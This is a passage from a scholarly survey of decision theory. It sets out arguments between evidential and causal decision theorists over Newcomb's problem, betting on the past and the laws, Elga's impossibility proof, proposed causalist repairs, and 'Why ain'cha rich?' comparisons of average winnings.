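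The result does not depend on these numbers, because on Lewis's account there is no case where Alice would win by affirming L but not by denying it. We have already seen this for the case where she actually affirms L. Suppose instead that she actually denies L, but would have won by affirming it. Then L is true in a world with the same past where she affirms it. If L were also true in the actual world, that past would have led her to affirm it here too. She denied it, so L is actually false and her denial wins. Under CDT, denying L is therefore always at least as good as affirming it, however confident she is of L. McNamara adds that CDT requires her to deny L if she gives any credence to the possibility that L would be false whether she affirmed or denied it.

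The bet on the laws is a worse problem for causalists than the bet on the past. In the bet on the past, CDT's verdict at least followed from its rule of holding fixed what Alice cannot affect, and a convinced two-boxer could accept it. In the bet on the laws, the same rule seems to require her to hold her credence in L fixed and affirm L. In Ahmed's words, CDT "violates the very principles that motivated it". Alice's preferences aren't strange, since any scientist would want to be right about the laws.

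Ahmed argues that every existing version of CDT has this problem, and that a causalist can escape only by accepting incompatibilism, the view that determinism rules out free action. He relies on a weak dominance principle that he thinks any causal theory must accept. It says that an act is permissible if the world where the agent does it is at least as good as any world where she acts differently but every particular fact she cannot affect is the same. Suppose Alice affirms L in one world and denies it in another with the same past. The two worlds need not share laws, because laws are not particular facts, but L cannot be true in both. If L is true where she affirms it, it is false where she denies it, and she wins in both. If L is false where she affirms it, she loses there, so denying it is no worse. The principle therefore permits her to deny L.

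### Elga's proof

Ahmed's arguments don't rule out a causal theory that nobody has thought of yet. Elga rules out a large class of such theories with a short proof about what he calls suppositional theories. In a suppositional theory, the value of an act is its expected value according to the credences the agent gets by supposing that she does it. These credences must obey the laws of probability and include a credence of 1 in the act itself. EDT and CDT are both suppositional theories. In EDT, supposing an act means conditionalising on it, while in CDT it means considering what would be the case if the agent did it.

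Elga uses two cases with the same acts and the same initial credences. In his version of Betting on the Laws, Alice affirms L by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. Her credence in L is above one half.

The other case, Newcomb on the past, is the strict version of Betting on the Past with the hands swapped. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, entails that Alice raises her hand now. She gains M if H is true and T if she keeps her hand down, where M and T are any positive amounts. If M is a million and T is a thousand, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem. Keeping her hand down gains her T whether or not H is true, and she can't affect H, so by causal dominance she should keep it down.

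If L is true, H must be true if she raises her hand and false if she keeps it down. Two of the credences in the table are therefore zero.

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. In Betting on the Laws, raising her hand wins if L is true, so it is worth a, and keeping it down wins if L is false, so it is worth d + f. For raising to be better,

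d + f < a.

In Newcomb on the past, raising is worth M(a + b). Keeping her hand down is worth Md + T, since she gets T for certain. For keeping it down to be better,

M(a + b) < Md + T, or a + b − d < T/M.

This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d cannot be above zero. Hence

a ≤ d − b.

Together, the two results imply d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. But b and f are credences, which cannot be negative.

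So one of three claims must be false:

- Alice should affirm L in Betting on the Laws.
- She should keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past.
- Some suppositional theory gives the right verdict in all such cases.

EDT gives up the second. If Alice is certain of L, conditionalising sets a and e to 1, so she should raise her hand in both cases. Lewis's counterfactuals give up the first. If Alice is certain of L and thinks H as likely as not, these counterfactuals set a, c, d and e to 0.5, so raising her hand is no better than keeping it down in Betting on the Laws.

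Elga also shows why causalists can't hold fixed everything that Alice cannot affect. If supposing either act left her credence in L unchanged, a and e would both equal that credence. If it also left her credence in H unchanged, d would equal a + b. The second row would then give 2a + b + f = 1, so a could be at most one half. But her credence in L is above one half, so she can hold fixed her credence about the past or about the laws, but not both.

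Elga, a causalist, does not say which of the three claims to reject. One could reject the first by saying that Alice's choice influences the laws, which is easier to believe if laws are only summaries of what happens. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory rejects the third and gives both causalist verdicts, but it faces proposed counterexamples. Most of the repairs that follow give up the second claim, at least for an agent who is certain of the laws, while still recommending two boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem.

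### Changing the counterfactuals

The philosopher Cian Dorr reverses Lewis's approach by keeping the laws and letting the past vary, though only in microscopic detail. McNamara reports an example of Dorr's that makes this attractive. Frank has spent his career defending L, which is true, and is debating Nancy, who thinks L has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, L would have been false and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake, which sounds absurd.

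If CDT uses Dorr's counterfactuals, Alice should affirm L, because L would still be true if she denied it. In Newcomb on the past, she should raise her hand, because H would be true if she did. If she is certain of L, the entries in Elga's table are the same under Dorr's counterfactuals as under EDT. But she should still take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, since a few displaced particles would not change what is in the box.

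This theory is no longer causal by Ahmed's dominance test, because it forbids a denial that the test permits. A defender could say that the remote past depends non-causally on Alice's act. But then the theory ranks acts partly by things they do not cause, and Ahmed's complaint seems fair.

Williamson and Sandgren raise a different problem. Suppose Alice is certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in an exactly specified state, and she must affirm or deny in print that it was. On Dorr's account, if she truly affirms it, the past would have been slightly different had she denied it, so her denial would also have been true. Dorr's account has therefore only moved the problem from the laws to the past, because CDT now permits her to deny a well-supported claim about history for the same reason that it permitted her to deny L.

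McNamara's theory sometimes lets the past vary and sometimes the laws. What we hold fixed in a counterfactual often depends on context. For example, we could say that if Caesar had fought in Korea, he would have used nuclear weapons, or that he would have used catapults. McNamara proposes that the salient question must have the same answer in both the actual world and the closest world where an agent acts differently. The possible answers must be causally independent of her act and compatible with each of her options.

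In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true, so Alice holds L fixed and affirms it. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the question is what the opaque box contains, so she holds its contents fixed and takes both boxes. The bet on the past raises questions about both H and L, and she can't hold both answers fixed. McNamara proposes holding neither fixed. Her credence that an act would have some outcome then equals her credence in that outcome given the act, by a result about the probability of conditionals. The theory therefore agrees with EDT and recommends the bet she is sure to win.

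The difficulty is saying which questions count. In Newcomb's problem, one could ask whether the predictor is accurate, and holding the answer fixed would favour one-boxing. McNamara excludes this question because the prediction's accuracy depends on what the agent does. That seems right if the predictor might be wrong. But the theory still reaches its verdict about betting on the past by reducing to EDT for that decision, which is awkward for a causalist.

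### Leaving out what the laws forbid

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's general framework but leave some possibilities out of the calculation. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past to which she gives credence 0.99. If it is true she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false she loses $10. But she knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. According to CDT, the bet is worth $9,899.90, but she can win the car only if the laws fail, so she should refuse.

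Their selective theory has three steps. The agent first strikes out any combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that she knows would violate the actual laws. For each act, she then rescales her credences in the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1. Finally, she calculates expected value as in CDT. For Simone, betting is worth −$10 and refusing $0. In Betting on the Past, the only remaining outcome is a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 gain for Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent strikes out nothing, so she still takes both boxes.

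Sandgren and Williamson deny that this is evidential reasoning. They say Simone ignores the car because trying to win it would be futile, given what she already believes about the laws, and not because betting shows that she won't win it. This distinction is reasonable, but they don't say how sure she must be that an outcome would violate the laws before she ignores it, or whether a credence of 0.99 is enough. Requiring certainty invites Ahmed's objection that a tiny chance of error should not reverse a decision.

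The selective theory does not handle Betting on the Laws by itself, because Alice does not know which choice L would forbid. Williamson and Sandgren offer two additions. One is to allow impossible worlds, so that the closest world where Alice denies L has the same past and laws as ours, even though together they rule out her denial. Whether L is true then doesn't depend on her choice, as causalists wanted. The other is to treat the bet as about whether L holds in this world, so that a miracle in some other world makes no difference. If someone insists that the bet is on L in the ordinary sense, Williamson and Sandgren can reply that it is not a coherent decision problem. That reply is hard to accept when the only choice is whether to affirm or deny a theory.

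Kment objects that this takes two unrelated repairs, and that they still fail when the bet includes a coin toss. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Let P be the proposition that the past and the actual laws determine that Alice keeps her hand down. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Given determinism, P is false if she raises her hand, so she has a 40% chance of winning, because she needs heads. If she keeps it down, P is true and she has a 60% chance of winning. But each act could lawfully win or lose, so Kment thinks the selective theory excludes neither outcome. If p is her credence in P, raising her hand scores 0.6p + 0.4 and keeping it down scores 0.6p.

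### Mixing the two theories

Kment's own rule, as we have seen, is to evaluate each act on the assumption that the facts beyond the agent's influence allow it. In effect, she uses EDT if those facts settle what she does and CDT if they leave her act open. When she doesn't know which is the case, she takes a weighted average:

value of A = w × (evidential value of A if the facts settle her act) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A if they do not),

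where w is her credence that the facts settle whether she does A, given that they allow it. In the bet on the past w is 1, so she takes Bet 2. The coin case also comes out right, with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. In Betting on the Laws, affirming is worth her credence in L given that the facts allow her to affirm it. If learning that they allow an act tells her nothing about L, she should affirm.

It sometimes does tell her something, however. Kment describes a case with three hypotheses.

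| Hypothesis | Credence | Is affirming possible? | Is denying possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and the past determines denial | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| L is true and the past determines affirmation | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| L is false and her act is open | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

Alice's credence in L is 0.7, and Kment chooses the other details so that her act is no evidence about L. To evaluate affirming, she drops the first hypothesis, which leaves L true with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying, she drops the second, which leaves L false with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. She should therefore deny L. Under EDT, affirming is worth 0.7 and denying 0.3.

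Kment accepts this verdict, but it conflicts with Ahmed's principle that, given two bets with the same stakes on matters you can't affect, you should take the one you think more likely to win. Kment replies with a case where raising your hand is a bet that the past determined you to keep it down, and keeping it down is a bet that the past did not determine this. If determinism is true, you lose either way, so the principle wrongly requires the bet on the more likely proposition. This refutes the general principle. But in the three-hypothesis case, affirming L is not self-defeating, and it is hard to believe that someone with a credence of 0.7 in L should deny it when her choice is no evidence against it.

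### Letting credences change during the decision

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco tries to keep both causalist verdicts. Elga's proof assumes that Alice uses the same credences to evaluate her acts in both cases. Fusco points out that an agent's credences can change as she makes up her mind, and that the prizes affect how they change.

For example, suppose a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go there. At first you are 75% confident that you will stay, so staying has a causal value of $7.50 and going has a causal value of $3.75. But if you set off for Secaucus, you become more confident that she predicted this, and going has the higher causal value once you are more than 40% confident that you will go. Fusco's view permits an act if no alternative has a higher causal value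 as you become certain that you will do it, so it permits either choice here.

Similarly, Alice can become confident that she will raise her hand in Betting on the Laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past. She starts with the same credences in both cases, but they differ by the time she acts, so the two inequalities in Elga's proof need not apply to a single set of credences. If she faces both problems at once, their payoffs are added together. Keeping her hand down then dominates only if T is larger than the prize for being right about L, so a causalist may give up T to win that prize.

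This blocks the proof, but it does not give Alice a causal reason to affirm L. On Lewis's account, whatever her credences, she would win by denying L whenever she would win by affirming it, so becoming confident that she will affirm L cannot make affirming score higher than denying. Dorr's counterfactuals would solve this, but if we use them, she should also raise her hand in Newcomb on the past if she is sure enough of L and M is large enough.

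To get both verdicts, Fusco seems to need a way of supposing an act that holds L fixed in one case and H in the other. Fusco deliberately says very little about how supposition works. Elga thinks a theory that changes what it holds fixed from one decision to another is worth exploring, but points out that it would need a rule for choices that are bets on both the past and the laws.

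## Do people who follow the evidence do better than people who follow causes?

Betting on the Past and Betting on the Laws rely on judgements about which bet an agent ought to take. Ahmed's other main argument against CDT compares how much money agents end up with. Evidentialists ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with far more money.

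Ahmed set the argument out in steps with the philosopher Huw Price, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces them:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore CDT commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational, because everyone knows in advance that it will do better on average. Causalists usually accept the four steps of the argument but reject its conclusion.

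### Why causalists think the comparison is unfair

Causalists say that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options. Almost every one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, and almost every two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates the reply with a case where the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each has thrown away $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is the same, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour. Evidentialists will insist on one difference. People know their eye colour before they choose, so even EDT tells them to take both boxes in Wells's case. In Newcomb's problem, the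 agent's choice is her evidence about what the predictor saw.

Ahmed agrees that, whatever is in the opaque box, an agent would get more by taking both boxes. He says this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists simply have an intuition that rational choice depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and that they keep to it despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who ignore this do better. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, replies that causalists do worse only because they get worse boxes. If a causalist and an evidentialist face the same boxes, the causalist always leaves with $1,000 more.

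Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to show that a two-boxer may have had the opportunity to win the million after all. In his example, Jones uses a machine with two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. A chip in Jones's brain detects a state that always occurs shortly before anyone decides to press M. If the chip detects it, a man named Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones presses O, the state never occurs, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, since nobody would have stopped him, and that he could not have done so without getting a million, because Black would have reprogrammed the machine first. Ahmed concludes that Jones could have got a million.

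The argument depends on the view, popularized by Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will, that someone like Black can take away an alternative without intervening. A causalist can reject that view here because the chip had detected nothing by the time Jones chose, so he would have got nothing if he had pressed M.

### The baseball bets

If a higher average return shows that a theory is right, EDT should never have a lower average return than CDT. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed a case where it does. In his case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and an agent must bet a small sum on one of the teams.

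| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | wins $1 | loses $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | wins $2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, the Red Sox bet brings her $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. So under EDT she backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, and her average return is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. Under CDT she backs the Yankees, because she can't affect the game and thinks they will probably win. Her average return is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70. (This assumes that she is still 90% confident in the Yankees after hearing the prediction, as she will be if she was evenly undecided between the bets.)

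Ahmed and Price (2011) object in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* that the example is subtly incoherent, and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Ahmed thinks we should count only the returns that are foreseeable given what the agent knows when she chooses. Red Sox backers make more than Yankees backers among people who hear that they will win, and lose less among people who hear that they will lose. Yankees backers do better overall only because they hear that they will win nine times out of ten, while Red Sox backers hear it one time in ten.

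This explains the averages correctly, but it closely resembles the reply that Ahmed rejects in Newcomb's problem. He won't compare people who heard different predictions, just as causalists won't compare people who faced boxes with different contents. Schwarz argues that Ahmed's way of grouping people assumes EDT, because judging a theory by the return an agent can expect from each act, given her information and given that she does it, is the same as asking whether the theory agrees with EDT. Ahmed complains in his book that causalists have no neutral reason for comparing only agents who face the same contents. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed has no neutral reason for his own grouping either.

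A causalist can still believe that rational people make more money, if she compares what people make with what they would have made by choosing differently. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives the figures for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. One-boxers make $900,000 on average, but would have made $901,000 by taking both boxes in the same series of games. Two-boxers make $101,000 and would have made $100,000 by taking one. By this measure two-boxing is always $1,000 better. The amounts alone don't determine whether to use this measure or Ahmed's, so Schwarz seems right that the argument can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

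### Cases where evidentialists end up poorer

Wells looks for a case where everyone has the same opportunities and evidentialists still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent must take the box, and can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, which changes nothing about what is inside. A predictor has foreseen which she will do and has set a light accordingly:

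| | Cheque in the box | Bill in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that she takes it for free | light on | on or off at random |
| Predicted that she pays | on or off at random | light off |

The agent can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose she looks, the light is on, and the predictor never errs. If she pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, so she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, it has a one in three chance of containing the bill, and her expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, paying has an expected value of about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. So under EDT she will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance and would rather avoid it, so she pays $2,000 not to see the light and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. A causalist, who faces the same odds on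 the coin toss, always takes the box for free, never pays to avoid the light, and gains $1,000 on average.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed argues in reply that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also gives a case where causalists do worse than evidentialists with the same opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects partly that the two agents in Wells's example have different evidence at the first stage, because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Weatherson answers that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them, so this objection would undermine Ahmed's own argument. Ahmed could reply that the difference in Newcomb's problem comes from the choice we are assessing, while in Wells's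 case it comes from a later one.

Weatherson offers a case that avoids this difficulty. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who has predicted her strategy but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, any sensible theory recommends "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", which gets her 44. The demon can therefore infer from "up" that the coin landed heads, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. One causal theory, defended by Gallow, recommends "up" after tails as well, so the demon learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. A chooser who follows this theory averages 34 after tails and 220 after heads, where a wrong guess pays her 400, so her overall average is 127. The two choosers make different choices only after tails, when they have the same beliefs.

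Weatherson concludes that counting winnings shows which theory it would have been best to adopt beforehand, not that EDT is false. Neither EDT nor CDT selects acts on that basis. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the evidentialist would be the richer of the two, although the prize has no bearing on what to do after tails.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a simpler case in which an evidentialist wastes money. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is usually red after tails and green after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. If he pays, some of the red lights he sees are rigged,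 so seeing one is weaker evidence of tails. Under EDT he should therefore pay, although people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation depends on a disputed view of what someone in John's position can infer from the light.

### Newcomb-Insurance

Two-boxers also argue, without comparing different people, that if you take one box, you know you would have been $1,000 better off taking both. Ahmed thinks this argument relies on a could-have-done-better principle: an option is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative would have. He argues that causalists can't consistently rely on this principle.

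Ahmed's Newcomb-Insurance case has two stages. In the first, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. In the second, before anyone opens the box, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Schwarz gives the totals in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*.

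| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against her | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet against her | $175 | −$25 |

At the second stage, any agent who is more than 75% confident that the predictor was right should bet on the predictor. If the agent took two boxes, she makes $25, but she would have made $75 by one-boxing and betting against the predictor, whatever the prediction was. If she took one box, she would have made $50 more by two-boxing and betting against the predictor, whatever the prediction was. So a causalist who trusts the predictor always makes a pair of choices that she knows is worse than another pair she could have made. An evidentialist does too, since she one-boxes and bets on the predictor, but she never accepted the principle.

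Weirich replies that the principle applies to single acts and not to sequences. An agent directly controls the option she is now choosing, but she controls a sequence only indirectly, by making each choice when it comes. A sequence is therefore rational if each choice in it is rational. Schwarz's discussion gives some support to treating acts and sequences differently. He adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and supposes that the predictor foresees everything except how the coin lands. On one version of CDT, an agent who could settle both stages at once would toss the coin and bet against the predictor, for an average of $75. If she chooses one stage at a time, she can take one box, bet on the predictor and make $125. The predictor responds to what the agent can settle in advance, so choosing a whole plan is a different problem from choosing its parts.

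Weirich's reply is consistent, but it makes the original argument less persuasive. "You know you would have been better off" sounds like a reason anyone should accept, and it is equally true of the two-stage sequence. Once causalists limit this reason to acts under direct control, it adds little to causal dominance, which evidentialists already reject.

### Dicing with Death

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Ahmed presents a case where you may die because you follow CDT. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and is waiting in the city he predicted. For a small fee, you can let a coin toss decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will use the coin but not how it will land.

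Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let p be your credence that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) and going to Damascus is worth 10p. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never recommends the coin, however small the fee. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* explains this in more detail. Under EDT, going straight to either city is worth almost nothing, so you should pay for the coin.

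Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that the calculation ignores how your credences change as you deliberate. If you lean towards Aleppo, you become more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks better, and vice versa. You end up evenly undecided, and something other than deliberation has to break the tie. If Death can't foresee how it will break, you survive half the time without paying the fee. If he can foresee it, you will die unless you toss the coin. Schwarz thinks CDT then approves of no option at all, which he admits is awkward. He tries to make it less so by supposing that the fee is the loss of both your arms. If you were certain you would toss the coin, you would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo would offer the same chance of survival with your arms intact.

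James Joyce defends CDT against cases of this kind in *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), a collection edited by Ahmed. Gallow's review, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, explains the defence using two vials. A predictor who is right 60% of the time has poisoned the vial she expected you to drink, and you can again pay a little to let an unpredictable coin decide. Joyce thinks you should deliberate until you are equally likely to choose either vial. Each then seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, so the coin is not worth paying for and you should just pick a vial. Picking, in Joyce's sense, means selecting between equally good options without regard to their value, so leaning towards one vial does not send you back to deliberating.

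Joyce suggests that people who want to pay are confusing this choice with another, in which they first decide whether to use the coin and only later, if they declined it, choose a vial. CDT recommends paying in that case, because your later pick is 60% likely to kill you and you can prevent it now. Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, can't see why the two cases should differ. In both, your deliberation is followed by a process that picks the poison 60% of the time. If that is a reason to pay when the process happens later, it should also be a reason when it happens at once. This objection seems right, since the danger is the same in both cases and the coin reduces it by the same amount.

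### What counts as an opportunity?

In his own chapter, Ahmed returns to the complaint that two-boxers had worse opportunities. According to Spencer's review *Newcomb's Problem*, Ahmed now accepts that a fair comparison must be between people with equal opportunities, but he distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. You have a C-opportunity to get a prize if you get it through what you do, or would have had a real chance of it if you had acted differently. You have an E-opportunity if your confidence that you will get it depends on what you currently intend to do. A two-boxer with an empty box had no C-opportunity to get the million. But if the predictor is fallible, everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same E-opportunities, and one-boxers still make more on average. Ahmed argues that E-opportunities are the ones that matter.

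Spencer doubts this, because you can improve someone's E-opportunities by deceiving her. If poor people in some country have no chance of becoming rich, convincing them that hard work will make them rich gives them an E-opportunity but no real one.

Spencer also describes a case where the difference between the two kinds of opportunity does not matter. You can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the box she expected you not to take, or in a random box if she expected you to take the envelope. A causalist who is evenly undecided between the boxes values each at $50, so she takes a box rather than the envelope. But people who take a box almost always get nothing. Spencer says that everyone here has the same opportunities of both kinds, so a causalist can't blame her poverty on worse options. This is a better "Why ain'cha rich?" argument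 than the original, though someone could accept it and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the C-opportunities are unequal.

The contributors to the volume do not agree about what a Newcomb problem is. José Luis Bermúdez counts a choice as one only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, and he argues, on grounds close to the tickle defence, that realistic cases fail this test. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that one-boxing may count as causing the earlier prediction. In that case CDT recommends one-boxing too, and what they call Newcomb's problem would not be one by Bermúdez's definition. Reuben Stern suggests that anyone who thinks she should take both boxes should also think that the predictor may be unable to foresee her choice. Gallow points out that someone who believes this is not facing a Newcomb problem by Joyce's definition.
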